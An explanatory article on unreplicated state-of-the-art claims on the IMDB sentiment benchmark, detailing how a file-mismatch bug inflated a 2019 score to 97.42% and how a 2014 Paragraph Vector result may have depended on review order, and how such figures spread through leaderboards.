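# Unreplicated state-of-the-art claims on public benchmarks, and how leaderboards carry errors into later comparisons

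## How a test score becomes the figure everyone compares against

In machine learning, a benchmark is a public dataset with a fixed test set and a metric, which researchers use to compare methods. Researchers with a new method usually test it on a few benchmarks and publish its scores in a table beside those of existing methods, called baselines. These tables are a large part of the evidence that one way of translating text, recognising speech or recommending films works better than another. The best score reported so far on a benchmark is called its state of the art.

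Researchers may measure every score in a table themselves, but they often copy some from earlier publications. Copying is legitimate and saves a lot of work, but it also carries any mistake in the earlier publication into the new table, and then into later tables that copy from it.

### Training, validation and test sets

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. It learns from a training set, a collection of examples that each come with the right answer, or label. Its success on those examples means little, because it could have memorised them. Researchers therefore count how often it is right on a test set, which they keep out of training.

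Most projects also need a validation set, which researchers use to make choices that training leaves open, such as when to stop or how heavily to penalise complicated solutions. If they instead choose the settings that score best on the test set, the test score comes out too high, because those settings happen to suit the test examples.

The simplest metric is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of test examples. The error rate is 1 − accuracy. When accuracy is close to 100%, the error rate is more informative. Raising accuracy by only two points, from 96% to 98%, halves the number of mistakes.

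A fixed public test set lets two groups compare methods without working together. If one group classifies a set of reviews in 2011 and another classifies the same reviews in 2019, they can compare their accuracies without sharing code. The comparison holds only if both follow the same evaluation protocol, meaning the full procedure behind a score, which covers the data split, preprocessing, tuning, metric, handling of ties and number of runs. Public access also has a drawback, because on many benchmarks anyone can download the test labels along with the inputs, so researchers score their own results. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers on evaluation written between 1981 and 2024. Recurring concerns in those papers include links between training and test data, rankings that change with the choice of split, and overfitting through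 repeated use of the same test set.

### The IMDB film reviews

Several wrong scores have involved the Internet Movie Database (IMDB) review benchmark. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) introduced it in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* because they had found a flaw in the collection that most people then used. Of the 2,000 reviews in that older set, 1,299 shared their film with at least one other review. In the standard random splits, about half of the test reviews had a companion in the training data on the same film with the same verdict, so a program could do well by learning that a certain character's name goes with praise. This is a mild form of data leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the model or the scoring procedure.

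The new dataset has 25,000 labelled reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, with no film in both halves and at most 30 reviews of any film. Positive reviews gave the film at least 7 out of 10 and negative ones at most 4; Maas and colleagues left out everything in between. The two classes are the same size, so random guessing gets 50% right. A further 50,000 reviews come without labels, and a program can learn from them how reviewers use words. TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, distributes the data in the same three parts as the original paper. There is no official validation set, and Maas and colleagues tuned their classifier by cross-validation, training on most of the training set, checking on the rest, and rotating until every part had served as the check.

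The IMDB test set has 25,000 reviews, so each review counts for 0.004 percentage points of accuracy, and a gain of 0.1 points means 25 more correct answers. Scores also vary by chance with the choice of test reviews. For an accuracy near 89%, the standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 25,000), or about 0.2 points, though much of this cancels when two methods are tested on the same reviews. A 2019 paper reported an accuracy of 97.42%, which was later replaced by 93.68%. The difference is 935 reviews, or 3.74 points, far more than the standard error.

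### From the authors' machine to the next paper's table

The best IMDB score in the 2011 paper was 88.89%. Maas and colleagues got it by giving a standard classifier both a description of each review based on word vectors their model had learned and a record of which words the review contains (a "bag of words"). The better version of the bag of words alone reached 88.23%, which is about 165 fewer reviews classified correctly. Part of the lead came from 50,000 extra unlabelled reviews, without which the same combination scored 88.33%. Two papers can therefore both report "accuracy on IMDB" even though one had three times as much text to learn from.

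The evaluation code compared the classifier's outputs with the labels and counted the matches. A fault in that code changes the score without changing the method. At this stage only the paper's six authors can notice such a fault, and whether they check for one depends on how careful they are.

Reviewers with the code and enough time could check a score before a conference or journal publishes it, but the rules rarely ask them to. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, encourages authors to upload code but does not require reviewers to read supplementary material, which includes the code (NeurIPS, 2026). Reviewers do have to judge whether a submission is technically sound and its claims well supported. If they choose to run the code, NeurIPS recommends an isolated environment because nobody has vetted it. Papi, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *When Good and Reproducible Results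 are a Giant with Feet of Clay*, examined the review forms of eight major venues or groups of venues. Five had an explicit score for reproducibility and three mentioned correctness, but none asked whether the code was correct. Many language models are also introduced in release reports that their developers post online without prior peer review.

Next, researchers copy the score into later papers. In the 2011 paper, for example, Maas and colleagues also tested their method on the older 2,000 reviews and printed four scores from earlier papers under their own. They did this carefully, using the same published splits and classifier setting as the earlier work, and they included a copied score of 90.20% although it beat their own best result of 88.90%. For the new IMDB data, the same four rows are marked "N/A" because no one had run those methods on it.

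Maas and colleagues ran several other baselines on IMDB themselves. One was latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that describes texts by their topics, which scored 67.42%. They left its settings at the defaults and mentioned work suggesting that tuning matters, but a later author who copies only the score omits that caveat. A copied score can mislead by being too low as well as too high, and a baseline that is too low makes every method compared with it look better.

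Anyone who copies a score could measure it again if the method is available and affordable to run, but no general rule requires this. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 release reports of language models whose parameters anyone can download. In 22 of them, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports, and in 8 the developers re-ran the competing models under one setup. Two language models coded the reports independently and mostly agreed, but no person has checked the coding yet. Türkoğlu notes that copying is sometimes the only choice, as when a competing model cannot be run. But readers who cannot tell which scores are copied cannot separate a difference between models from a difference between protocols.

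### Two kinds of leaderboard

A leaderboard is a ranked list of scores on a benchmark. The oldest kind collects scores that people have already reported. *Automated Early Leaderboard Generation From Comparative Tables* (2018) describes such lists as "organically emerging", with experts in an area putting the names and scores of the best algorithms into a table because newcomers have no other quick way to find them. The dataset's maintainers need not be involved. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page, the official home of the IMDB data, has no ranking, only a list of publications that use the dataset, with one entry, the 2011 paper.

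Software now collects many of the scores that appear on leaderboards. *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards* (2025) surveys systems that extract the task, dataset, metric and score from papers. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used a language model to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers about machine learning on networks, such as molecules or citation links. In a test on one table, several models correctly transcribed every figure they extracted. Transcription errors therefore no longer seem to be the main problem, but a figure that was wrong in the paper goes onto the leaderboard unchanged.

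With so many results collected on one leaderboard, Ritzert could look for baselines that were too low, which would otherwise have been hard. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly worse than another paper had already reported for the same method on the same dataset. The true rate of weak baselines may be lower. Ritzert concedes that results from incompatible protocols may have been listed together, and the analysis counted any difference as significant when neither paper gave a spread across runs. Still, the finding bears on how far readers can trust the baseline rows of a table.

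Leaderboards that collect scores from papers also depend on the people who enter them. The benchmark *LEGOBench* (2024) took its rankings from Papers with Code, a website that listed results from papers, and relied on the site to match each score to the right paper, even when the score appeared only as a baseline in another paper. Its limitations section also warns that people could add incorrect results to existing leaderboards to favor a group or organisation.

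Operators of the other kind of leaderboard run the systems themselves. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, name two for language models, Stanford's HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Every entry goes through one protocol, so a developer's arithmetic slip or generous scoring rule has no effect on the ranking. The operators need access to each system and enough computing power to run it, which is one reason why lists of collected scores have been much broader. Some errors remain. A bug in the operators' evaluation code affects every entry, and a model that was trained on the test questions will still score too high.

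Whichever list a score is on, the last step is for a new paper to call it the state of the art. By then the writer may be three documents away from the people who measured the score. The writer could check the original paper or its code, but nothing requires this.

### Ways of checking a score

To re-run a method is to execute the original authors' code again on the same data. To re-implement it is to write the method anew from its description and score it under the same protocol. Either becomes an independent re-evaluation when people other than the original authors do it. (Desai and colleagues use "independent" differently, for work that does without the original code.)

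A re-run can catch a misprinted figure, missing or broken code, or a result that came from one lucky run. It will normally repeat a bug, because the same faulty program gives the same faulty number. Papi and colleagues demonstrated this with the Conformer, a widely used design for speech recognition, finding at least one bug in each of six popular open-source versions. They tested whether the transcripts changed when the program processed recordings in batches, with blanks added to the shorter ones so that all had the same length, instead of one at a time. The batch size should make no difference to the transcript, but in all six versions it did.

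Papi and colleagues then measured the effect of the bugs by putting them back into their corrected version. Without the bugs, the word error rate, roughly the share of words that the system gets wrong, was 10.73% whether the batch held 1, 10 or 100 recordings. With three bugs, it was 11.32%, 14.25% and 54.56% respectively. Someone who re-ran the buggy code at a batch size of 1 would have got a respectable score every time. They also found that the buggy systems could still beat rival designs, so a good result did not show that the code was correct. These bugs were in the model, but the same reasoning applies to evaluation code.

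Reading a study's code can reveal errors that re-running it misses. Desai and colleagues recount a 2017 study in which Just and colleagues reported 91% accuracy at identifying suicidal thoughts from brain scans. The code and part of the data were public. Re-running the code would only have returned the same 91%, but when Verstynen and Kording examined the code and data, they found that information from the held-out cases had influenced the choice of features. The journal eventually retracted the paper.

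A re-implementation may expose a bug in the evaluation code, because whoever writes the new version has to write that code too and is unlikely to make the same mistake. It can also reveal tricks that the original researchers used but never described. For these reasons, Desai and colleagues rate it as the more rigorous check. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) avoided looking at the original code even where it was public, so that it could not influence his reading of the paper. But a new version that reuses the old scoring script will have the same bug, and one that uses a test set overlapping with the training set will have the same leak. When the results don't match, it is also unclear at first whether the new version contains a mistake or the original description left something out. Re-implementation is also slow, and *What Do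 Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) calls this side of the subject highly understudied.

An unreplicated score is one that nobody else has obtained again, which doesn't mean it is wrong. Working without the original code, Raff reproduced 63.5% of 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. This doesn't show that the rest are wrong, because his success also depended on his skill and patience and on how fully the papers described their methods. A confirmed result also doesn't have to match the original exactly. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, compared 513 original scores with later attempts to reproduce them, and only 14.03% of the pairs were identical. Training usually begins from random numbers, so two runs of the same program can produce different scores. A gap of 0.2 points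 on IMDB is therefore no cause for suspicion, but a gap of several points needs an explanation.

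## The 97.42% accuracy reported on IMDB in 2019

*Sentiment Classification using Document Embeddings trained with Cosine Similarity* (Thongtan and Phienthrakul, 2019) reported a method that classified 97.42% of the IMDB test reviews correctly. The next best method in its comparison, at 95.80%, was a version of BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a very large amount of general text. Pretrained models with BERT's network design, the transformer, led most text benchmarks in 2019. The new method learned only from the IMDB data, and its last step was a classifier that statisticians had used for decades.

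The 97.42% figure stood as the state of the art until May 2022, when Bingyu and Arefyev traced it to a bug and corrected it to 93.68% in *The Document Vectors Using Cosine Similarity Revisited*.

### How the method turns a review into numbers

A classifier needs each review as a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector. Thongtan and Phienthrakul made two vectors for each review and joined them end to end.

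The first vector records which n-grams, or short runs of words, occur in the review. They used single words, pairs and triples, so "not worth watching" counts as a unit as well as three separate words. Naive Bayes weighting, a technique from 2012, then gives each n-gram a weight that depends on how unevenly it is spread between the two classes of training review:

weight = log (frequency in positive reviews / frequency in negative reviews)

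Suppose a phrase turns up in 60 negative training reviews and 3 positive ones. Its weight is log(3/60), or about −3.0. A phrase that is equally common in both classes gets a weight of 0. (In practice a small constant added to each count keeps the ratio finite.)

The second vector is a document embedding, a list of 500 numbers that a small neural network learns for each review. The network starts with random vectors for every review and n-gram, then adjusts them until each review's vector points in roughly the same direction as the vectors of its n-grams. As a result, reviews with similar wording end up close together. The approach is based on Paragraph Vector, a 2014 method whose own IMDB score is the subject of the next section.

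Earlier versions measured the match between a review vector v and an n-gram vector w with the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A dot product also grows when the vectors get longer, so the network can improve its fit without changing any directions. Thongtan and Phienthrakul replaced it with the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

cos θ = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

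Dividing by the two lengths removes their influence, and the result always lies between −1 and 1. For each n-gram in a review, the network also draws five n-grams at random and tries to make this quantity small:

−log σ(α cos θ) − Σ log σ(−α cos θ′)

Here θ is the angle between the review and the n-gram that occurs in it, θ′ is the angle between the review and a random n-gram, and the sum runs over the five random ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The first term shrinks as the true n-gram moves closer to the review, and the second shrinks as the random ones move away. Without the multiplier α, the network could never output a probability above about 0.73, because a cosine never exceeds 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73. Thongtan and Phienthrakul set α to 6, which raises the maximum to about 0.998.

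The network learned from the text of all 100,000 reviews in the dataset, including the test reviews. This is generous, but it does not leak the test labels, because the training step uses no labels.

The change to cosine did help. Averaged over five runs, the document vectors alone reached 93.13%, against 92.14% with the dot product and 92.45% with a dot product that penalised long vectors. The bug did not affect these three scores. Thongtan and Phienthrakul had tuned each version separately on a fifth of the training data, and warned that the switch to cosine might not account for the whole gain.

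The last step is logistic regression. It multiplies every number in the joined vector by a learned weight and adds up the products to get a single number, the logit. A logit above zero means a favourable review, and a logit far from zero means a confident verdict. Since the joined vector is just two vectors end to end, the logit is a sum as well:

logit = part from the document vector + part from the n-grams + a constant

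The legitimate reason for combining the two parts is that one can decide the classification when the other gives no clear prediction. The bug raised the score in the same way.

### Two reviews in one row

The program read the reviews from two preprocessed files, one for the document vectors and one for the n-grams. Both files held the same reviews in four blocks of 12,500: positive training, negative training, positive test and negative test. But within each block, the two files listed the reviews in different orders.

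Either file can be used on its own without error. Every line in the third block is a positive test review, so a program that labels reviews by block labels them correctly whatever their order. But the program built the joined vectors by pairing lines with the same number in the two files, as if they came from the same review. Joined vectors therefore combined the document vector of one review with the n-grams of another. If the order within a block is random, only about one review in the block gets its own n-grams by chance.

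The program would have run without any sign of a fault. The two halves had the right sizes, the number of rows matched the number of reviews, and the label was correct for both halves because the two reviews always came from the same block.

The effect on accuracy is easiest to see with invented logits. Take two positive test reviews. One is easy, full of plain praise. The other is hard, perhaps because the reviewer spends most of it complaining about the sequel. Leaving out the constant, the sums might look like this:

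| Document vector from | N-grams from | Logit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy review | Easy review | 3.0 + 2.5 = +5.5 | Right |
| Hard review | Hard review | −0.8 − 0.6 = −1.4 | Wrong |
| Easy review | Hard review | 3.0 − 0.6 = +2.4 | Right |
| Hard review | Easy review | −0.8 + 2.5 = +1.7 | Right |

With correct joins, the classifier gets one of the two reviews wrong. With the halves swapped, it gets both right without learning anything new about the hard one, because the easy review supplies enough evidence for both.

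This is data leakage, because the swap works only if the partner has the same label. Choosing a partner for the hard review requires already knowing that it is positive, and someone classifying a new review would not know its label. Thongtan and Phienthrakul wrote no code that looked up the test labels, but the labels leaked in because the files were sorted by label and the program relied on the order of the lines.

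A rough calculation suggests how much such a swap can raise accuracy. The document vectors alone misclassify 6.87% of the test reviews, and the n-grams alone misclassify 8.71%. In a correctly joined row, these mistakes tend to coincide because both halves often misclassify sarcastic or mixed reviews. In a swapped row, the halves come from unrelated reviews, so their mistakes are roughly independent. Both halves would then be wrong in only about 0.6% of rows, or 150 of the 25,000. In about 14% more, only one half is wrong, and the more confident half determines the prediction. Classifiers are usually more confident when they are right, so most of those rows are also classified correctly. The published score implies 645 mistakes in all.

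### What the re-evaluation found

Bingyu and Arefyev came across the mismatch while trying to understand why such a simple method did so well. They could find it because Thongtan and Phienthrakul had published their code, although simply re-running it would only have reproduced the 97.42%.

With each review's document vector joined to that review's own n-grams, the accuracy was 93.68%. The document vectors alone get 93.13% and the n-grams alone 91.29%, so combining them adds 0.55 points to the better of the two. The same bug had inflated the scores of two other combinations that Thongtan and Phienthrakul published, which used the two dot product versions of the document vectors. The table converts all of these scores into numbers of misclassified test reviews, rounded to the nearest review.

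| System | Published accuracy | Mistakes | Correct accuracy | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-grams + cosine vectors | 97.42% | 645 | 93.68% | 1,580 |
| N-grams + penalised dot product vectors | 97.17% | 708 | 93.35% | 1,663 |
| N-grams + dot product vectors | 96.95% | 763 | 93.16% | 1,710 |
| Cosine vectors alone | 93.13% | 1,718 | unchanged | 1,718 |
| N-grams alone | – | – | 91.29% | 2,178 |

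The true number of mistakes was almost two and a half times the published number. The method's corrected accuracy is 2.12 points below that of the BERT system it had seemed to beat.

Bingyu and Arefyev then shuffled the pairs on purpose in four tests, which scored 96.58%, 61.80%, 97.43% and 91.64%. One design would explain all four scores: they shuffled either among reviews with the same label or across both labels, and did each with only the test reviews shuffled and again with the training reviews shuffled as well. On that reading, each test isolates a different part of the explanation.

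A classifier trained on correct pairs scores 93.68% on correct test pairs and 96.58% when the test reviews are shuffled within their class. Because the classifier is the same in both tests, the extra 2.9 points must come from the arrangement of the test set, not from any skill at judging reviews.

When the shuffle ignores labels, it pairs about half of the reviews with one from the opposite class, and the same classifier's accuracy drops to 61.80%. If pairs with matching labels still score about 96.6%, mismatched pairs must score only about 27%. The gain from shuffling therefore depends on pairing reviews that have the same label.

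The 97.43% comes from shuffling both the training and the test reviews within their classes, which is what the faulty program did by accident. It differs from the published 97.42% by 0.01 points, or two or three reviews. This is the strongest evidence that the bug alone explains the published score. The extra 0.85 points over the first test would come from training the classifier on swapped pairs, which fits its weights to them.

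A classifier that trains on pairs shuffled across both classes learns to largely ignore the half of its input that is noise and rely on the other half. The 91.64% accuracy is close to the 91.29% from the n-grams alone, as expected if the document vectors were the shuffled half.

The method is still useful after the correction. Bingyu and Arefyev compared the document vectors with RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer closely related to BERT, on training sets of different sizes. RoBERTa was clearly better with many labelled reviews, but the document vectors were better with only 10 or 20. Bingyu and Arefyev also found a faster and better way to train the vectors, using the Naive Bayes weights to choose which n-grams to train on. The 2019 paper's smaller claim, that cosine similarity beats the dot product on this dataset, also still holds.

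### Signs that were visible earlier

The size of the increase, from 93.13% to 97.42%, was itself a reason for suspicion. Adding the n-grams appeared to remove 1,073 of the 1,718 mistakes (62%) that the document vectors made alone. The network learns those vectors by predicting which n-grams occur in a review, so the vectors and the n-grams draw on much the same information, and it would be odd if adding the n-grams corrected most of the errors.

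*Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* (2014) reports results for a similar combination on the same data. A classifier based on Naive Bayes weighted n-grams scored 91.87% alone, 92.39% with sentence vectors added, and 92.57% with a language model added as well. Adding the sentence vectors removed about 6% of the mistakes and gained 0.52 points, close to the 0.55 points that the 2019 combination gains when the join is correct. Gains can be larger when both components are weak. In the same 2014 experiments, two models that scored 86.6% and 88.73% reached 90.4% together, a gain of 1.67 points over the better model, but this is still far below the 4.29-point gain reported in 2019.

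The other two combinations in the 2019 paper were another clue. Adding n-grams raised accuracy by between 4.29 and 4.81 points for all three kinds of document vector. The same code combined the features in all three cases, so the results amounted to one piece of evidence rather than three independent confirmations. Their agreement was just as compatible with a fault in that code as with a real improvement.

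Neither clue proves that the score was wrong, because simple methods sometimes beat complicated ones and some surprising scores are real. But they were reason enough to check it, and checking would have been easy because the code was public and the last step of the method needs no special hardware. Thongtan and Phienthrakul wrote that they needed to test on more than one dataset, in case their results looked good only because the settings happened to suit IMDB. A second dataset might also have exposed the bug, if its files had not been sorted in the same way.

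Later work on the test labels gave another reason for doubt. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets and paid workers to judge them. They estimated that 2.9% of the IMDB test labels, or 725 reviews, are wrong or doubtful. If all 725 are wrong, a program that classified every review correctly would score 97.10%. A score of 97.42% means only 645 disagreements with the official labels, so the program would have to match the faulty label on at least 80 of the mislabelled reviews.

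The 97.42% is suspicious because it exceeds the 97.10% implied by a 2021 estimate of wrong labels, but 97.10% isn't an upper limit. An IMDB label records the reviewer's star rating, and the estimate counts it as wrong if other readers think it doesn't fit the text. A program trained on 25,000 reviews labeled the same way could learn reviewers' habits that an outside reader would miss, such as a warm tone that goes with four stars out of ten. The estimate also leaves out any wrong labels that the software failed to flag, so the true share could be higher. Nobody could have used it to question the score in 2019, and it is mainly useful for judging new IMDB scores. Above about 97%, further gains may come more from predicting doubtful labels than from reading reviews well.

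### How long the figure lasted, and where it went

Thongtan and Phienthrakul (2018) had already reported a new state of the art of 97.4% in March 2018, in *Similarity measurement for sentiment classification on textual reviews*, using the same combination of cosine vectors and weighted n-grams as the 2019 paper. The same bug probably explains that result, although nobody seems to have examined the earlier experiment separately. The error lasted two years and ten months counting from the 2019 paper, or more than four years counting from the 2018 one.

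During that time other researchers used the score as a yardstick. *Big Bird*, a 2020 paper, introduced a language model for long documents and tested it on IMDB among other datasets. *Big Bird* (2020) has a results table whose top row gives the state of the art for each dataset, copied from earlier publications. The IMDB entry is 97.4, with a reference to Thongtan and Phienthrakul. Below it are RoBERTa with 95.0 and Big Bird with 95.2, both averaged over five runs. (The table uses a metric called micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when every review has exactly one label.)

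Big Bird was 1.5 points, or about 380 reviews, ahead of the method listed as best on IMDB, but a reader of that table would conclude that it was 2.2 points behind. Even without the mistake, Big Bird would not have held the record, since another transformer, XLNet, had already scored 96.21% in 2019. For nearly three years, though, the mistake gave researchers who looked up IMDB reason to believe that word counts and a small network beat the best pretrained models on this task.

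Thongtan and Phienthrakul accepted the finding and corrected their paper. The ACL Anthology, the online archive of computational linguistics, now lists two versions. Version 2 corrects the three inflated scores, and a footnote to them gives the old scores and explains the mismatched files. In it, Thongtan and Phienthrakul write that they "regretfully made a mistake" in not checking that the documents matched, and they refer readers to Bingyu and Arefyev for the details. The footnote is undated, but it must be from 2022 or later because it cites Bingyu and Arefyev's paper. The abstract now gives a "competitive accuracy of 93.68%".

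Authors seldom correct a score this openly, but even a good correction replaces the old score in only some of the places that record it. *Requesting Corrections*, the Anthology's guidance for authors, says that the original version stays online next to the revised one. The complete proceedings volumes still contain only the original papers, and the Anthology cannot control how search engines and other users of its data handle a change. The catalogue entry for the corrected paper is still dated July 2019. Anyone who follows the reference in *Big Bird* today will therefore find a 2019 paper whose abstract gives 93.68%, and will have to notice the second version to understand where 97.4 came from.

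The 2018 paper is a separate publication, and its abstract in the repository of Mahidol University in Thailand, where both authors worked, still includes the 97.4% figure and the words "new state of the art". Some websites that rank IMDB results also still show the old figure, as the section on Papers with Code discusses. HyperAI's *Sentiment Analysis On Imdb* leaderboard, which collects scores from papers, lists the method at 93.68%, with the note "re-evaluated" and a reference to Bingyu and Arefyev.

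### The best score on IMDB today

The best IMDB result is harder to name without the 97.42% score. XLNet's 96.21% is among the highest scores HyperAI lists, so a 2019 model would still be near the top. The best combination in Bingyu and Arefyev's experiments, RoBERTa with improved document vectors, has 95.94% on the same list, against 95.79% for RoBERTa alone. *Big Bird* reports 95.0 for RoBERTa, so two research groups' scores for what appears to be the same model differ by 0.8 points. Ranking systems that score within a point of each other therefore means little unless someone has run them under one evaluation protocol.

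*Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (Gosai, De and colleagues, 2026) surveys two decades of work and reports accuracies of 94–97% for transformers and 97–98% for recent large language models. The second range refers to "standard benchmarks" in general, not to a particular model tested on the 25,000 IMDB reviews. It is weaker evidence than a measured score because a reader cannot trace it to a single experiment. On this evidence, the best well-supported accuracy on IMDB is between 96% and 97%, and a present-day language model may well do better.

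Part of the difficulty with the newest models is that their developers have moved on to harder tests. Good systems make about 1,000 mistakes on IMDB, and some 725 of its labels are themselves disputed, which leaves little room to show progress. Large models can also do well on it without any training on the labelled reviews. HyperAI lists Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, at 95.39% when given only an instruction and the review. That is 1.71 points above the corrected score of the 2019 method, which was trained on 25,000 labelled examples.

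Language model results on IMDB also need a check for test reviews in the training data. The reviews and their labels have been on the web since 2011, so a model trained on a large web crawl may have been trained on the test reviews and their ratings. Two outsiders could find Thongtan and Phienthrakul's error because it was in a few lines of public code. Test reviews in a language model's training data are hard for outsiders to check for, because most developers do not publish that data.

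## The Paragraph Vector result on IMDB from 2014

The document vectors in the 2019 paper derive from Paragraph Vector, a method that Quoc Le and Tomas Mikolov of Google published in 2014. Its IMDB score also seems to have depended on the order of reviews in a file, and Mikolov helped discover this. Unlike the 2019 paper, the 2014 paper still reports its original score.

### The method and its score

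Le and Mikolov (2014), in *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents*, wanted to turn a text of any length into a fixed-length vector without using labels. They trained a network to predict the next word of a review from the few words before it. Each word has a vector that all reviews share. Each review also has a vector of its own, which goes into every prediction within that review and comes to hold what the last few words leave out, such as the subject or the tone. The network joins these vectors into one long vector h and computes

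y = b + U h, and probability of word w = e^(y_w) / Σ e^(y_i)

where b and U are weights that all reviews share, y has one entry for each word in the vocabulary, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Le and Mikolov called this version distributed memory, or DM. A simpler version, distributed bag of words (DBOW), drops the preceding words and makes the review's vector predict words from the review on its own. The 2019 method builds on DBOW.

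For IMDB, Le and Mikolov learned the word vectors from 75,000 reviews, leaving out the 25,000 test reviews. To get a vector for a test review, they froze the rest of the network and adjusted only that vector until it predicted the review's words well. They then joined a DM vector and a DBOW vector, each of 400 numbers, and fed the result into a small neural network that predicted whether the review was favourable.

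Paragraph Vector had an error rate of 7.42% (92.58% accuracy), or 1,855 misclassified reviews. Its distributed memory (DM) model reached 7.63% on its own. The best earlier method in Le and Mikolov's table, a classifier using Naive Bayes weighted words and word pairs, had an error rate of 8.78%. They copied that score and the other twelve baseline scores from a 2012 paper. Paragraph Vector misclassified 340 fewer reviews than that classifier, a notable lead because, as they remarked, simple word counts were hard to beat on long texts.

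### Mikolov's check

Later in 2014 Mikolov, by then at Facebook, worked with Grégoire Mesnil, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Yoshua Bengio on *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews*. They implemented Paragraph Vector themselves as one component of a combined system. It scored 88.73%, making about 960 more mistakes than Le and Mikolov had reported.

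To close the gap, they followed Le's suggestion to use hierarchical softmax, which the 2014 paper also describes. The formula above requires a sum over the whole vocabulary for every predicted word, which is slow, and researchers use two shortcuts to avoid it. Hierarchical softmax arranges the vocabulary as the leaves of a binary tree, so that predicting a word becomes a series of left-or-right choices. Negative sampling, which the 2019 method also uses, compares the right word with a few random ones.

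With that change, Mesnil and colleagues got 92.6%, but only when they left the training and test data unshuffled. They wrote in a footnote, "we consider this result to be invalid", and used 88.73% in their tables.

They had something to gain from rejecting the higher figure. Their combined system scored 92.57%, which they presented as a new state of the art over the 2012 classifier's 91.22%. If they had accepted 92.58%, they would have missed the record by two or three reviews. But Mikolov was rejecting his own record, and the group published the code for its experiments.

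### How the order of a file can give away labels

The IMDB download keeps positive and negative reviews in separate folders. A script that reads one folder after the other therefore produces a file sorted by label in blocks of 12,500, like the two files behind the 2019 error, so a review's label can be inferred from its position.

Mesnil and colleagues did not explain how the vectors could come to encode a review's position in the file. One likely route is through the weights that all reviews share. Training changes these weights slightly with every prediction, so after thousands of favourable reviews in a row they have adapted to the vocabulary of praise. The next review's vector is trained against these adapted weights, so vectors from the same part of the file share a similarity that does not come from the reviews' own wording.

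A test review might read "I cried for an hour and then I called my brother," which hardly shows whether the reviewer liked the film. In a sorted file, though, the network processes it in the middle of 12,500 favourable reviews. If that long run of praise affects the test vectors in the same way as the training vectors, a classifier that has learned the pattern will label this review correctly. Shuffling removes the clue because the preceding reviews are then a mix of favourable and unfavourable ones. Hierarchical softmax may strengthen the effect, since every prediction starts at the top of the tree and changes the weights there.

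This would be a form of data leakage. As with the 2019 bug, easier reviews would help classify a hard one with the same label. But this leakage would occur even in a program that handles every review correctly, if the file is sorted.

The order of the test reviews explains the result of the check better than it explains the original experiment. If Le and Mikolov froze the network before they computed the test vectors, as they wrote, the shared weights could not change from one test review to the next, and the order should not have mattered. Either the experiment differed from its description or the 92.58% had another cause. Mesnil and colleagues found an invalid way to get the number, which is good reason to distrust it, but they did not establish that Le and Mikolov got it that way.

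### Other attempts to reproduce it

Many programmers learned of Paragraph Vector through gensim, a free Python library for analysing text, where it is called Doc2Vec. Gordon Mohr, a gensim developer, tried to match the published error rate. Le and Mikolov had joined the word and review vectors end to end in DM, but the example code Mikolov released only averaged them, so Mohr wrote the joined version himself.

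In December 2015, Lau asked on a mailing list how Mikolov's doc2vec differed from gensim's (Lau, 2015, *Comparing Mikolov's doc2vec to gensim's doc2vec*). Mohr replied that nobody he knew of had matched the Paragraph Vector paper's error rate, and wrote, "Something is missing or mistaken in the paper's reporting." Lau had the same impression from reading a discussion on the mailing list for word2vec, Mikolov's earlier program for word vectors.

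The gensim developers published their own attempt as *Doc2Vec Tutorial on the IMDB Sentiment Dataset*. They shuffled the reviews before training, but the reason they gave was to improve training, not to avoid leakage. Their best error rate was 10.26%, from DBOW alone. They mention trying larger vectors and other changes, none of which came close to 7.42%.

In *Learning Document Embeddings by Predicting N-grams for Sentiment Classification*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2015) extended DBOW to predict short runs of words. As a starting point, they tested a version that predicts single words, which is essentially plain DBOW. The table compares these results with the original ones.

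| Source | Version | Accuracy | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and Mikolov | DM and DBOW joined | 92.58% | 1,855 |
| Le and Mikolov | DM alone | 92.37% | 1,908 |
| Mesnil and colleagues, shuffled | not specified | 88.73% | 2,818 |
| Li and colleagues | DBOW | 89.60% | 2,600 |
| gensim tutorial | DBOW | 89.74% | 2,565 |
| gensim tutorial | DM and DBOW joined | 89.49% | 2,627 |
| gensim tutorial | DM alone | 77.42% | 5,644 |

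Three groups using different programs and settings got between 88.7% and 89.8% with their best versions. None of them copied the original experiment exactly. The gensim vectors had 100 dimensions instead of 400, and all three groups used a linear classifier, while Le and Mikolov reported that a small neural network did better. The classifier probably does not explain the gap, because Mesnil and colleagues reached 92.6% on unshuffled data and reported using a linear classifier for all their results.

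The low score for DM alone is weaker evidence. The gensim developers used the joined version, which has many more weights to learn. They found that it improved with longer training but never caught up with DBOW.

On these figures, Paragraph Vector would not have set a record in 2014. An accuracy of 88.73% would have ranked fifth of the fourteen methods in Le and Mikolov's IMDB table, and 89.74% would have ranked second, both behind the 2012 classifier based on words and word pairs.

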